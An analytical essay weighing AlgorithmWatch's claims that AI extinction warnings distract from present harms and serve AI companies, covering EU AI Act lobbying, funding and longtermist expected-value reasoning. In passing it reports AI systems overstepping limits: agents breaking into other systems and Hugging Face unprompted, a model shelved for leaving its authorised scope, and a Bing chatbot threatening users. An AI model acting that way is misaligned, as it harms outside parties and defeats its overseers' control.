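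The experiments cannot support that. Participants rated each kind of risk separately and could give them all the top score, so the test did not include the scarcity in the first premise. The first two studies also had people rank the risks, which comes closer, but the article's main results leave out the rankings. The researchers chose which headlines people saw, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off it. Five headlines in one sitting are also much less exposure than two years of news. Above all, the participants were members of the public, and their answers do not show how legislators divide their time or foundations divide their budgets.

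*More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI* reports a similar result from a much smaller experiment. Friedrich surveyed 82 people as a project for a course on AI safety, and BlueDot Impact's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals* describes them as students. Respondents gave more support to policies against AI bias if they had first answered questions about AI safety (a coefficient of 0.23), while answering questions about bias first made no significant difference to their views on safety. The sample is too small for these results to be conclusive.

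Late in 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself nearer the safety camp, examined whether that spring's warnings had distracted from present harms. He looked beyond surveys to new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, funding, and the parallel with environmentalism. People searched for prominent critics such as Bender and Raji, and for organisations that work on present harms, about as often after the warnings as before, or more often. The critics gained followers at least as fast as before.

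Grunewald then estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for other subjects, controlling for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI. The estimates are right only if no hidden cause drives both kinds of search, and Grunewald calls them weak evidence. Some people may also have looked up the critics because the critics were attacking the warnings, which would show interest in the dispute more than in present harms such as false accusations of fraud. Häggström takes the findings to mean that AI ethics, the research field closest to the digital-rights groups, gained attention and resources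 during 2023, but he sees too many confounders for a strong causal conclusion.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cast doubt on the second premise, at least as it applies to the public. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that extinction messages have not produced lasting mobilisation. They find that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction warnings have little influence on the public, and the groups have more reason to worry about the warnings' effect on ministries than on public opinion.

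### Funding

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports a complaint from the ethics side that existential risk draws away money and talent, and that those who focus on it are better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential positions. It also reports that some on the safety side deny any imbalance.

Even an imbalance in funding would not prove that money had been diverted from work on present harms. Open Philanthropy's $336 million is a loss to that work only if the funder would otherwise have given it to that work. A donor who chose AI safety out of fear of extinction would more probably have funded work on another danger of that size, such as pandemics.

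Grunewald checked two large American funders of work on present harms, the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation. Several organisations they support received major grants in 2023, and on 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for this kind of work, without giving a timeline. Grunewald acknowledges that these figures rule out only a quick and severe loss of funding, because foundations can take many months to decide on a grant. The figures also don't show what happened to groups in Berlin or Brussels.

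The claim is more plausible for public money. A government pays for an AI safety institute from the same budget that has to cover regulators and courts. Müller and Spielkamp mention British state support for alignment research, but they do not link it to any cut elsewhere.

### Lawmaking

Swoboda and colleagues have given the distraction argument its most careful academic treatment. Most of them are philosophers in Belgium, and one, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They reconstruct the argument from press articles and blog posts, in two premises. The first says that talk of existential risk has four effects:

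- more hype and investment;
- technology executives who dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves;
- companies that steer the discussion towards future risks;
- political leaders who aim their bills at future developments.

The second premise says that if these effects occur, the talk distracts from present harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find ChatGPT a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. On legislation, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. This order was also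 Grunewald's main example. They judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported" but allow that some distraction is possible. For example, a person worried about present harms may want to clean biased data first, which someone worried about extinction may think useless.

Their case has gaps. The Californian legislature had already spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed, so the veto is poor evidence that catastrophic risk took nothing away from other subjects. They take much of their evidence on attention and policy from Grunewald, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. All the legislation they examine is American. Their reconstruction of the argument is also narrower than it needs to be, since a parliament could run out of time for present harms even if no executives were involved.

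The European evidence for a distraction effect is mixed. The European Parliament voted against biometric mass surveillance two weeks after the extinction statement, which is hard to reconcile with a strong effect. According to *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI*, a group of members of the Parliament wrote their own version of the pause letter, despite doubting its claims about existential risk, and this may even have sped up the AI Act. The finished Act disappointed digital-rights groups on surveillance and predictive policing. But the governments that wanted exemptions for their own police had reason to want them regardless of the extinction warnings, and Kayser-Bril's dates fit this explanation at least as well as his own.

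Better evidence of crowding-out would have to come from inside the negotiations. A negotiator might recall dropping a safeguard for fundamental rights to make room for a rule on frontier models, or successive drafts might show such safeguards shrinking as the frontier rules grew. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to this, because one draft downgraded fundamental rights. Grunewald sees a little evidence of crowding-out in the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, but he discounts it because international meetings tend to choose dangers that cross borders.

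### Shared causes, shared remedies

Brauner and Chan offer a different argument against the third premise. They argue that work on extinction need not take much from work on present harms, because both problems have the same root causes. One is that developers do not know how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended. Their example is a system for allocating health care by need, which used past spending as a measure of need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the system discriminated against them. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. They cite Microsoft, which rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch tax authorities, which replaced human judgement with software in the name of efficiency.

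They propose four remedies that would help with both problems:

- democratic oversight of the computing power and data that companies use to build AI;
- audits by independent third parties;
- human oversight of critical decisions, and no AI at all in very dangerous uses such as lethal autonomous weapons;
- a shift of money from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its effects, with much more public funding for researchers outside the industry.

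The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal fits Brauner and Chan's second cause, weak accountability, much better than their first, loss of control. Nobody had lost control of the model, but weak accountability let officials go on using it for years. An auditor could have caught the nationality field, but a government monitoring large computing centres would never have detected a model of that kind. Auditors can also compete for the same budget when one tests whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons and another inspects a welfare office. Brauner and Chan admit that the work sometimes differs, and their argument reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

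They also compare AI with climate change, where governments have to deal with air pollution and current disasters while preventing worse weather later. Grunewald is less comfortable with the comparison. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths, and he thinks it is fair to ask whether concern about the climate has drawn attention away from it, though he does not find a clear answer.

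The aims of reducing existential risk and reducing present harm conflict on some policies. A commenter on Friedrich's post points out that many analysts of existential risk wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, to slow the race between them, although concentrating power this way makes present harms worse. The commenter adds that a government that believed in the risk would sacrifice significant civil liberties to reduce it. For a digital-rights group, losing civil liberties is surely a more serious worry than losing press coverage.

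### How the two camps came to compete

Häggström finds the hostility between the two camps strange at first sight, since both want AI to benefit people. He attributes it mainly to competition, real or imagined, for attention and resources. The complaints increased sharply after the two open letters of spring 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side, though he had expected the two sides to accuse each other in roughly equal measure.

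He suggests three psychological reasons why many in AI ethics dismiss the risk, and labels them speculation. First, speakers who routinely open their talks by dismissing the *Terminator* films may come to believe that the subject is silly. Second, people who see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone alike. Third, safety advocates, himself included, appealed to generations thousands or millions of years away, which may have made the matter sound as if it could wait. He now thinks they should simply say that people alive today could die.

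A simpler explanation for the one-sidedness is that people complain about losing attention when they think they have lost it. Safety advocates had little to complain about in 2023, when presidents and prime ministers were repeating their words. By the summer of 2026, Weiß was making the complaint in the other direction. Häggström's second reason also fits AlgorithmWatch poorly, since the group takes long-term risks seriously.

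He adds a third camp, the accelerationists, who think the real danger is that regulation will slow AI down. He sees the ethics and safety camps as natural allies against them. The *Le Monde* signatories had described much the same opponent when they complained about leaders who see only growth and profit.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. People's views on how to allocate resources, and even on whether those resources are zero-sum, tend to follow from how likely they think this is. Grunewald came to a similar view and decided that the debate about distraction was not very important, because agreement about the size of the risks would end it. Such agreement would settle whether "distract" is the right word, but the third and fourth premises would still need an answer. Someone who thinks extinction fairly likely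 can still ask whether warning about it leaves people like the Dutch parents worse off, and if it does, has a reason to help make up for that.

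## The argument that extinction warnings serve AI companies

In his AlgorithmWatch article of 17 April 2026, Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it helps them escape regulation. This is a harsher charge than the distraction argument, which can be right even if everyone who warns of extinction is sincere.

### The tobacco comparison

The article begins with a meeting of the heads of several American cigarette companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Scientists had linked smoking to disease, and the executives feared the government would act on the findings. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly. Other industries copied the tactic, and Kayser-Bril says technology companies still use it. In a lawsuit over addictive design in March 2026, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak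 to blame the companies.

He argues that companies are doing something new with AI by pointing to a future catastrophe. In the spring of 2023, the AI Act was under negotiation and threatened the companies' profits, while politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the pollution of public information. Talk of the end of civilisation made those problems look small and the companies look indispensable, since only the people who had built such dangerous systems seemed able to control them.

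He offers two signs of bad faith. Executives including Elon Musk called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, but none of them paused. He also says Musk used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a capsule transport system that exists only in theory, to stop plans for a high-speed railway in California.

At the end of the article, Kayser-Bril allows that the executives may have agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting, but his argument doesn't depend on this. He thinks it more likely that they saw how powerful the story was and pushed ahead with it. Politicians and journalists probably found the story easier to relate to than statistical bias.

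The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had made a similar charge three years earlier. Sætra and Danaher's *Resolving the battle of short‑ vs. long‑term AI risks* (2023) reports that she called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the AI Act.

The comparison with tobacco has a weak point, because cigarette makers played down a danger in their product, while AI companies proclaim one. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always minimized the risk of catastrophe, which he takes to show how radical the new strategy is. It may equally suggest that warning people that a product could kill them is usually bad for business. Sætra and Danaher point out that a company that wants to avoid regulation must look responsible and also avoid anything risky enough to make governments step in. An extinction warning may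 make a company look responsible, but it also gives governments a strong reason to intervene.

### What the argument would need

The argument combines claims about what companies intended, what they gained, and what governments did as a result.

Proving intent would require internal papers or testimony. Historians can describe the tobacco companies' plans because lawsuits made such papers public. Kayser-Bril cites nothing comparable from an AI company. The hyperloop story concerns one man and a railway, not AI companies. The failure to pause also has a less sinister explanation, since a company that stops alone falls behind those that continue.

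The claim that companies gained from the warnings doesn't depend on intention, and after his concession the argument relies mostly on that claim. Supporting it requires comparing what the companies gained from the warnings with what they lost. They could gain influence over the rules, or investors impressed by such powerful products. They could also lose customers or face new laws.

The claim that extinction warnings led officials to change the law in AI companies' favour requires evidence that a rule was weakened after the warnings and that the two were linked. Minutes of a meeting or a negotiator's recollection could show that link. Evidence that officials repeated the warnings is not enough.

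Even if all this were proven, it would not show that extinction is unlikely. Sætra and Danaher distinguish evaluating a risk from the politics of talking about it. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from warnings about fire, but the danger of fire is real. A company's financial interest in a warning is only a reason to look for evidence from someone else.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

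*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) provides the best evidence that an AI company said one thing in public and another in private. Perrigo obtained documents from the Commission through freedom-of-information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work.

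The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out both that amendment and earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave providers of the most powerful models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. A month earlier, Altman had asked the US Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful systems. He had also told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew.

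Perrigo showed the paper to two people from the digital-rights groups. Chander of EDRi said OpenAI "got what they asked for". Leufer of Access Now found it confusing that the company asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures the legal minimum.

These documents support a general distrust of what companies say about regulation. They support Kayser-Bril's argument less directly, because the lobbying they record began in 2022, before either open letter. In Chander's reading, OpenAI relied on arguments that AI is useful and benefits the public. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for looser rules. The industry had effective ways to weaken the Act without mentioning extinction.

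### Von der Leyen's speech of September 2023

Kayser-Bril's main European example is Ursula von der Leyen's speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. He complains that she repeated the May statement and then, "a few seconds later", praised the voluntary rules of American companies.

She did quote the statement in full, according to the official text, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023). But more than 300 words separate the quotation from her mention of the voluntary American rules, and in between she asked Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. She presented the American rules as an example of dialogue with developers. In Europe, she said, the Commission would work with companies so that they voluntarily committed to the Act's principles before it came into force.

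Two other details support his argument better. Extinction is the only specific danger from AI that von der Leyen names in that part of the speech, and she does not mention biased welfare software or facial recognition there. She also called for a global body on AI, modelled on the climate panel IPCC, that would include technology companies alongside scientists and independent experts. Including the companies is a modest example of the influence he describes.

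He attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They were only two of its signatories, and von der Leyen herself attributed the warning to hundreds of "developers, academics and experts".

The later history of the Act does little to support his argument. In January 2024 the Brussels think tank CEPS published *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress*, which expressed relief that the extinction risk from the speech did not appear in the Act and concluded that EU regulators had apparently not been swayed. CEPS was sharply critical of such warnings and would have had good reason to complain if they had influenced the Act. If the warnings had any effect on the final Act, they more likely made it stricter, through the extra duties for providers of the most powerful models.

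Kayser-Bril doesn't describe how von der Leyen pushed to weaken the Act within months of the speech. The clearest weakening under her presidency is the Omnibus, which the Commission proposed more than two years later, in November 2025. In July 2025, the heads of 44 large European companies had asked her to pause the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness, according to CGTN's *Top European companies urge European Commission to halt AI Act* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*. This explains the weakening much better than a 2023 quotation about extinction does.

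Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, argue more broadly that the warnings already influence policy. Besides the speech, they cite the Commission's choice of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent voice on existential risk, to chair a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. They also cite the Californian bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed. These are better examples of influence than anything in AlgorithmWatch's article, but they count against its argument. The bill would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large companies legally liable, and a company hoping to escape regulation would be very unlikely to want those measures.

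### The scholars' letter of November 2025

Von der Leyen faced a similar complaint two years later, about promises rather than threats. At the EU's annual budget conference on 20 May 2025, she said that AI had once seemed likely to approach human reasoning only around 2050 and that "now we expect this to happen already next year".

On 10 November an open letter asked Ursula von der Leyen to retract her comments on superintelligence. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published it, and Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, treats it as the council's own. More precisely, it was a letter from scientists and scholars. It first had 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* describes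 their fields as ranging from computer science to psychology and sociology. A week later there were more than 200 signatories, as Shrishak and Birhane (2025) report in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. Shrishak is a senior fellow at the council, and Birhane leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin.

The council had asked the Commission for the basis of the claim. After what the signatories call a lengthy process, the Commission disclosed that it had relied on statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. The signatories dismiss these as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" in their opening, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces. They asked von der Leyen to assess such claims diligently and to seek impartial scientific evidence. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission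 President to withdraw AI comment* reports a spokesperson's reply, which was much weaker than the sentence in the speech. The spokesperson said that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested.

The disclosure shows company heads' claims reaching a president's speech without an independent check, the kind of evidence that Kayser-Bril's argument mostly lacks. The effect on policy is less clear. In the excerpt published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, von der Leyen used the sentence to argue that the EU budget should be more flexible because nobody could foresee what AI would need. Shrishak and Birhane find the same belief in the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects coming models to advance "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They link such enthusiasm to real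 costs, including a plan to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

None of this depends on a fear of extinction. The scholars object that the Commission believed what companies said about the power of their products. A warning about superintelligence can also make those products seem powerful, which is probably why critics so often treat hype and warnings of doom as one subject. But a government that believes the warning may restrict AI, rather than spend money on it as governments do when they believe the companies' promises.

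### Who was worried, and since when

The first two names on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories are Hinton and Bengio, both university professors, and academics from Berkeley and Tsinghua are listed near the company heads. Their presence weakens the idea that companies invented the warning, but companies can still benefit from a worry that scientists sincerely hold.

These scientists' demands are more telling, because companies trying to escape the AI Act would not want them. In October 2025, Hinton and more than 700 others called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and has public support, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) counted three members of the European Parliament among them and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the first companies affected. Bengio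 also signed a letter urging the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia whose director signed it too.

The industry is also divided. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, criticised Amodei over his warnings.

The worry is also older than the dispute over the AI Act, and official papers mentioned it earlier than Kayser-Bril allows. In October 2016, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a scenario in which humans are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". MIRI, an American non-profit that studies the risk, quotes the passage at length in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The American paper Kayser-Bril cites from 2016 may be a second report, on jobs, which the administration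 released in December and announced in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). His claim that such papers never mentioned societal collapse is still wrong. Sætra and Danaher note that in 2021 the US National Intelligence Council also listed "runaway AI" as an existential risk alongside nuclear war.

He is right that the emphasis changed. The October report concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little impact on current policy, because a government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended dealing with existing security, privacy and safety risks and funding research on future ones. By contrast, in 2023 the Commission president mentioned such fears in her most important speech of the year. But a desire to escape the AI Act cannot explain how these fears arose. Bareis and colleagues note that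 Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, seven years before the Commission proposed the Act.

### Company conduct in 2026

If companies warn of disaster only because it pays, they should lose interest when someone proposes slowing them down. In July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack, a letter with company backing, "Pacing the Frontier", raised the possibility of a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". The companies wanted the option to pause later, with support from a third party. A sceptic will liken this to the 2023 pause letter, since asking for an option does not commit a company to anything. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this,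 according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

The White House accord of 29 September fits Kayser-Bril's account better than anything von der Leyen did. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The American government let the companies supervise themselves after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other people's systems. It is unclear from the text alone whether the companies or the president wanted this arrangement.

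There is evidence on the other side. A day earlier, Reuters (2026) had reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI was dropping the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Unlike a letter, dropping the release probably cost the company money, although another breach might have cost it more.

A determined critic can fit all of this into the theory that extinction warnings serve AI companies. The critic can interpret support for a law as an attempt to shut out smaller rivals, opposition as an attempt to escape the law, and a cancelled release as publicity. But we can't learn anything about companies from a theory that fits anything they might do. Leufer's 2023 complaint contains a better test, which is proposing to make the safety measures a company advertises legally binding and seeing whether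 it agrees.

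## AlgorithmWatch's case against longtermism and AGI forecasts

A company's motives can't settle whether a warning is sound. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper of September 2025, Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp examine the reasoning behind such warnings. They criticise forecasts that treat AGI as certain and longtermist calculations that put preventing extinction ahead of almost everything else.

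AlgorithmWatch does not deny long-term risks, and it wants "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". In a note on hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic, it says both companies are right to prioritize testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It also accepts that future people matter morally. It objects to making AGI the sole focus of policy and to longtermism, which in its view turns concern for the future into a reason to neglect the present. It accuses longtermists of technological determinism, false precision and an illusion of neutrality.

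### AGI as destiny

Technological determinism is the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp see it when people say that AGI might arrive and then reason as though it will. People who reason this way treat AGI as a constraint on every other policy choice, although governments could promote or prevent it. They debate how to align superintelligence with human values and stop asking which AI systems they want and who should build them.

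Their main example is Sam Altman, who wrote in early 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and suggested, on their reading, that it could come that year. They also quote the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who estimated that the effective cognitive labour of AI models was growing more than twentyfold a year. The British government's Alignment Project, which supports research on controlling "the systems of tomorrow", also seems to be based on the assumption that somebody will build them.

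Altman's forecast has held up poorly. Experts did not agree at the end of 2025 that anyone had built AGI, and as of October 2026 they still don't. The passage from MacAskill and Moorhouse has held up better because it was conditional, saying that for business to go on as usual, current trends would have to "effectively grind to a halt". Instead, models kept improving through 2026, and by July some could break into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to.

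Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites forecasts from August 2021 of how AI would perform on four benchmarks. By June 2022, the best results on two of them were outside the ranges that forecasters had considered 90 percent likely.

Even a forecast that comes true can be of little use to a government. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the figure, but only because the question defines intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, a definition they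 think is too weak to matter for policy.

People can warn about AGI without assuming that it is inevitable. According to Shulman and Thornley, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AGI over the next century at 10 percent. He estimated a 50 percent chance that people will build human-level AGI by 2120 and a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe if they do, then multiplied the two.

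Some people who warn about AGI want to stop it, including Hinton and the others who called for a ban on superintelligence. In a note, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp cite a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, as a pessimistic form of determinism. The article's title ends with "We Need to Shut it All Down". Yudkowsky may believe that AGI will come if nobody intervenes, but he must think governments can stop it, since he asks them to, and so he agrees with AlgorithmWatch that building AGI is a choice.

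The objection does apply to people who treat the building of AGI as settled and discuss only its safety. Company heads often talk this way. Governments come close to it when they fund research on aligning future systems without asking whether to let companies build them.

### The expected-value argument

AlgorithmWatch uses "false precision" to mean a calculation that looks rigorous but rests on guesses. The calculation uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives.

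In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend strong longtermism, which treats effects on the far future as decisive. They define the far future as everything more than about a century away. Their most cautious estimate of the number of future lives is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. It assumes ten billion people per century for a million years, a period they base on how long mammal species last, with no settlement of space and no conscious machines.

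Suppose a government can cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. The expected gain is

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁸ = 100 million lives.

By this calculation, the tiny cut in risk would be worth a hundred times as much as using the same money to save a million people now, with certainty. Greaves and MacAskill use an even smaller cut, a millionth of one percentage point, and count it as equal to saving a million lives.

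Loi, Müller and Spielkamp object that once extinction enters the calculation, a government can dismiss the human rights of people alive today as unimportant by comparison. They overstate the mathematics a little with the phrase "virtually infinite future generations". Greaves and MacAskill's numbers are enormous but finite, so it still matters how small the probability is and how effective the spending is.

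Greaves and MacAskill compare different ways of spending $100. Insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria, save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table shows their estimates of the expected lives saved per $100 spent on three large risks, depending on how many future lives they assume.

| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
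|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

In the most cautious version of Greaves and MacAskill's argument, which assumes 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety does more good per dollar than bednets, but asteroid detection and pandemic prevention do less. The figure for AI rests on two guesses, that the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century is at least 0.1 percent, and that $1 billion, carefully spent, would avert 1 percent of such catastrophes. Together these imply that $1 billion would reduce the risk by one in 100,000. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide such estimates for AI safety, so this version of their argument depends on the estimate with the least evidence behind it.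 That would have helped AlgorithmWatch's case, but the position paper doesn't examine the figures.

The think tank CEPS had instead objected that longtermists set the discount rate at zero. Governments usually discount future costs and benefits, so that they count for less the later they come. At only 1 percent a year, saving a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as saving one today. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument would fail if people's welfare counted for even modestly less merely because they live later, but they reject only that kind of discounting. CEPS defended discounting by citing inflation and opportunity costs, which are reasons to discount money, and the risk that a future benefit never materialises, which an expected-value calculation already covers through its probabilities. CEPS also accused longtermists of overlooking pandemics,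 although Greaves and MacAskill include them.

### Opinions without a reference class

AlgorithmWatch responds that the probabilities in the calculation are opinions. Tossing a coin many times shows how likely it is to land heads, but the arrival of AGI can't be repeated, so researchers poll experts for their personal judgements.

The position paper relies here on Narayanan and Kapoor, who ask how a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class, but there is no such class for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither provides evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. A forecaster could also use a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because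 they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable model of the risk from AI.

The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no way to tell whose judgement to trust. A good record on elections is little evidence that someone can predict an event unlike any other. It is also very hard to identify people who exaggerate rare dangers from their track records. In one of their thought experiments, two forecasters both know every true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show which was better.

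The published estimates do vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) cites a study in which the estimates of a concerned group and a sceptical group differed by a factor of 250. Even Shulman and Thornley, who use such estimates, note that machine-learning researchers' answers in one survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording.

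The position paper suggests that longtermists confuse opinions with frequencies, but Greaves and MacAskill use subjective probabilities deliberately. They have "some sympathy" with the complaint that their numbers are arbitrary, but reply that some numbers are unreasonable even if nobody can prove them wrong. On their cautious estimate, bednets would be more cost-effective only if the product of the two guesses about AI were 4,000 times too high. They think it unreasonable to put the product that low, though they call the issue contentious. In their conclusion, they list these cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points of their case.

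The two groups in Lohn's example differ by only 250, far less than the margin of 4,000, but their disagreement concerns only the size of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill cite no survey for their other guess, how much $1 billion would help. Safety research could fail or even backfire, and their only response is that it would be overly pessimistic to think success no more likely than harm.

Maximizing expected value can also lead to strange choices when the probabilities are perfectly known. For example, someone might have to choose between saving a thousand people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has an expected value a thousand times higher, yet anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They tentatively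 answer that a cut in risk of one in 100,000 is not that small, since people sensibly wear seat belts to guard against smaller dangers.

### Eight billion people alive today

Extinction is worth worrying about even without counting a hundred trillion future lives. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1 percent risk of killing them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths, nearly the population of Germany. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent, the figure is still about 30 million. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this logic, although they think the probabilities are baseless. They write that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk would mean that governments should spend vastly more on prevention and consider stopping AI development, which is why they attack the probabilities so hard.

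Shulman and Thornley do the full calculation for the United States. They propose measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the measures would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and discount at 7 percent a year. The benefit comes to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures would be worth their cost even if future generations counted for nothing.

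However, the figure of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgement, and AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. Most of the money would go on pandemics, for which Shulman and Thornley can also cite how often something as bad as Covid-19 occurs. Their calculation is much better evidence for spending on pandemics than for spending on AI.

Shulman and Thornley share part of AlgorithmWatch's complaint. They think a government that followed strong longtermism would cut medical care, Social Security and the arts for minuscule reductions in existential risk, and would lose the support of most of its citizens. They advise longtermists to base their political arguments on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp write that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as longtermist frameworks dominate. That seems too pessimistic, since Shulman and Thornley address longtermists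 directly and tell them to keep longtermism's central premise out of most public policy.

### Setting priorities without a number

Longtermism aside, AlgorithmWatch may not be entitled to ignore the probabilities even if they are baseless, because a government has to divide its budget with or without them. If it pays for audits of welfare software but not for tests of frontier models, it has ranked the two dangers, and leaving the probabilities unstated does not make that ranking better founded.

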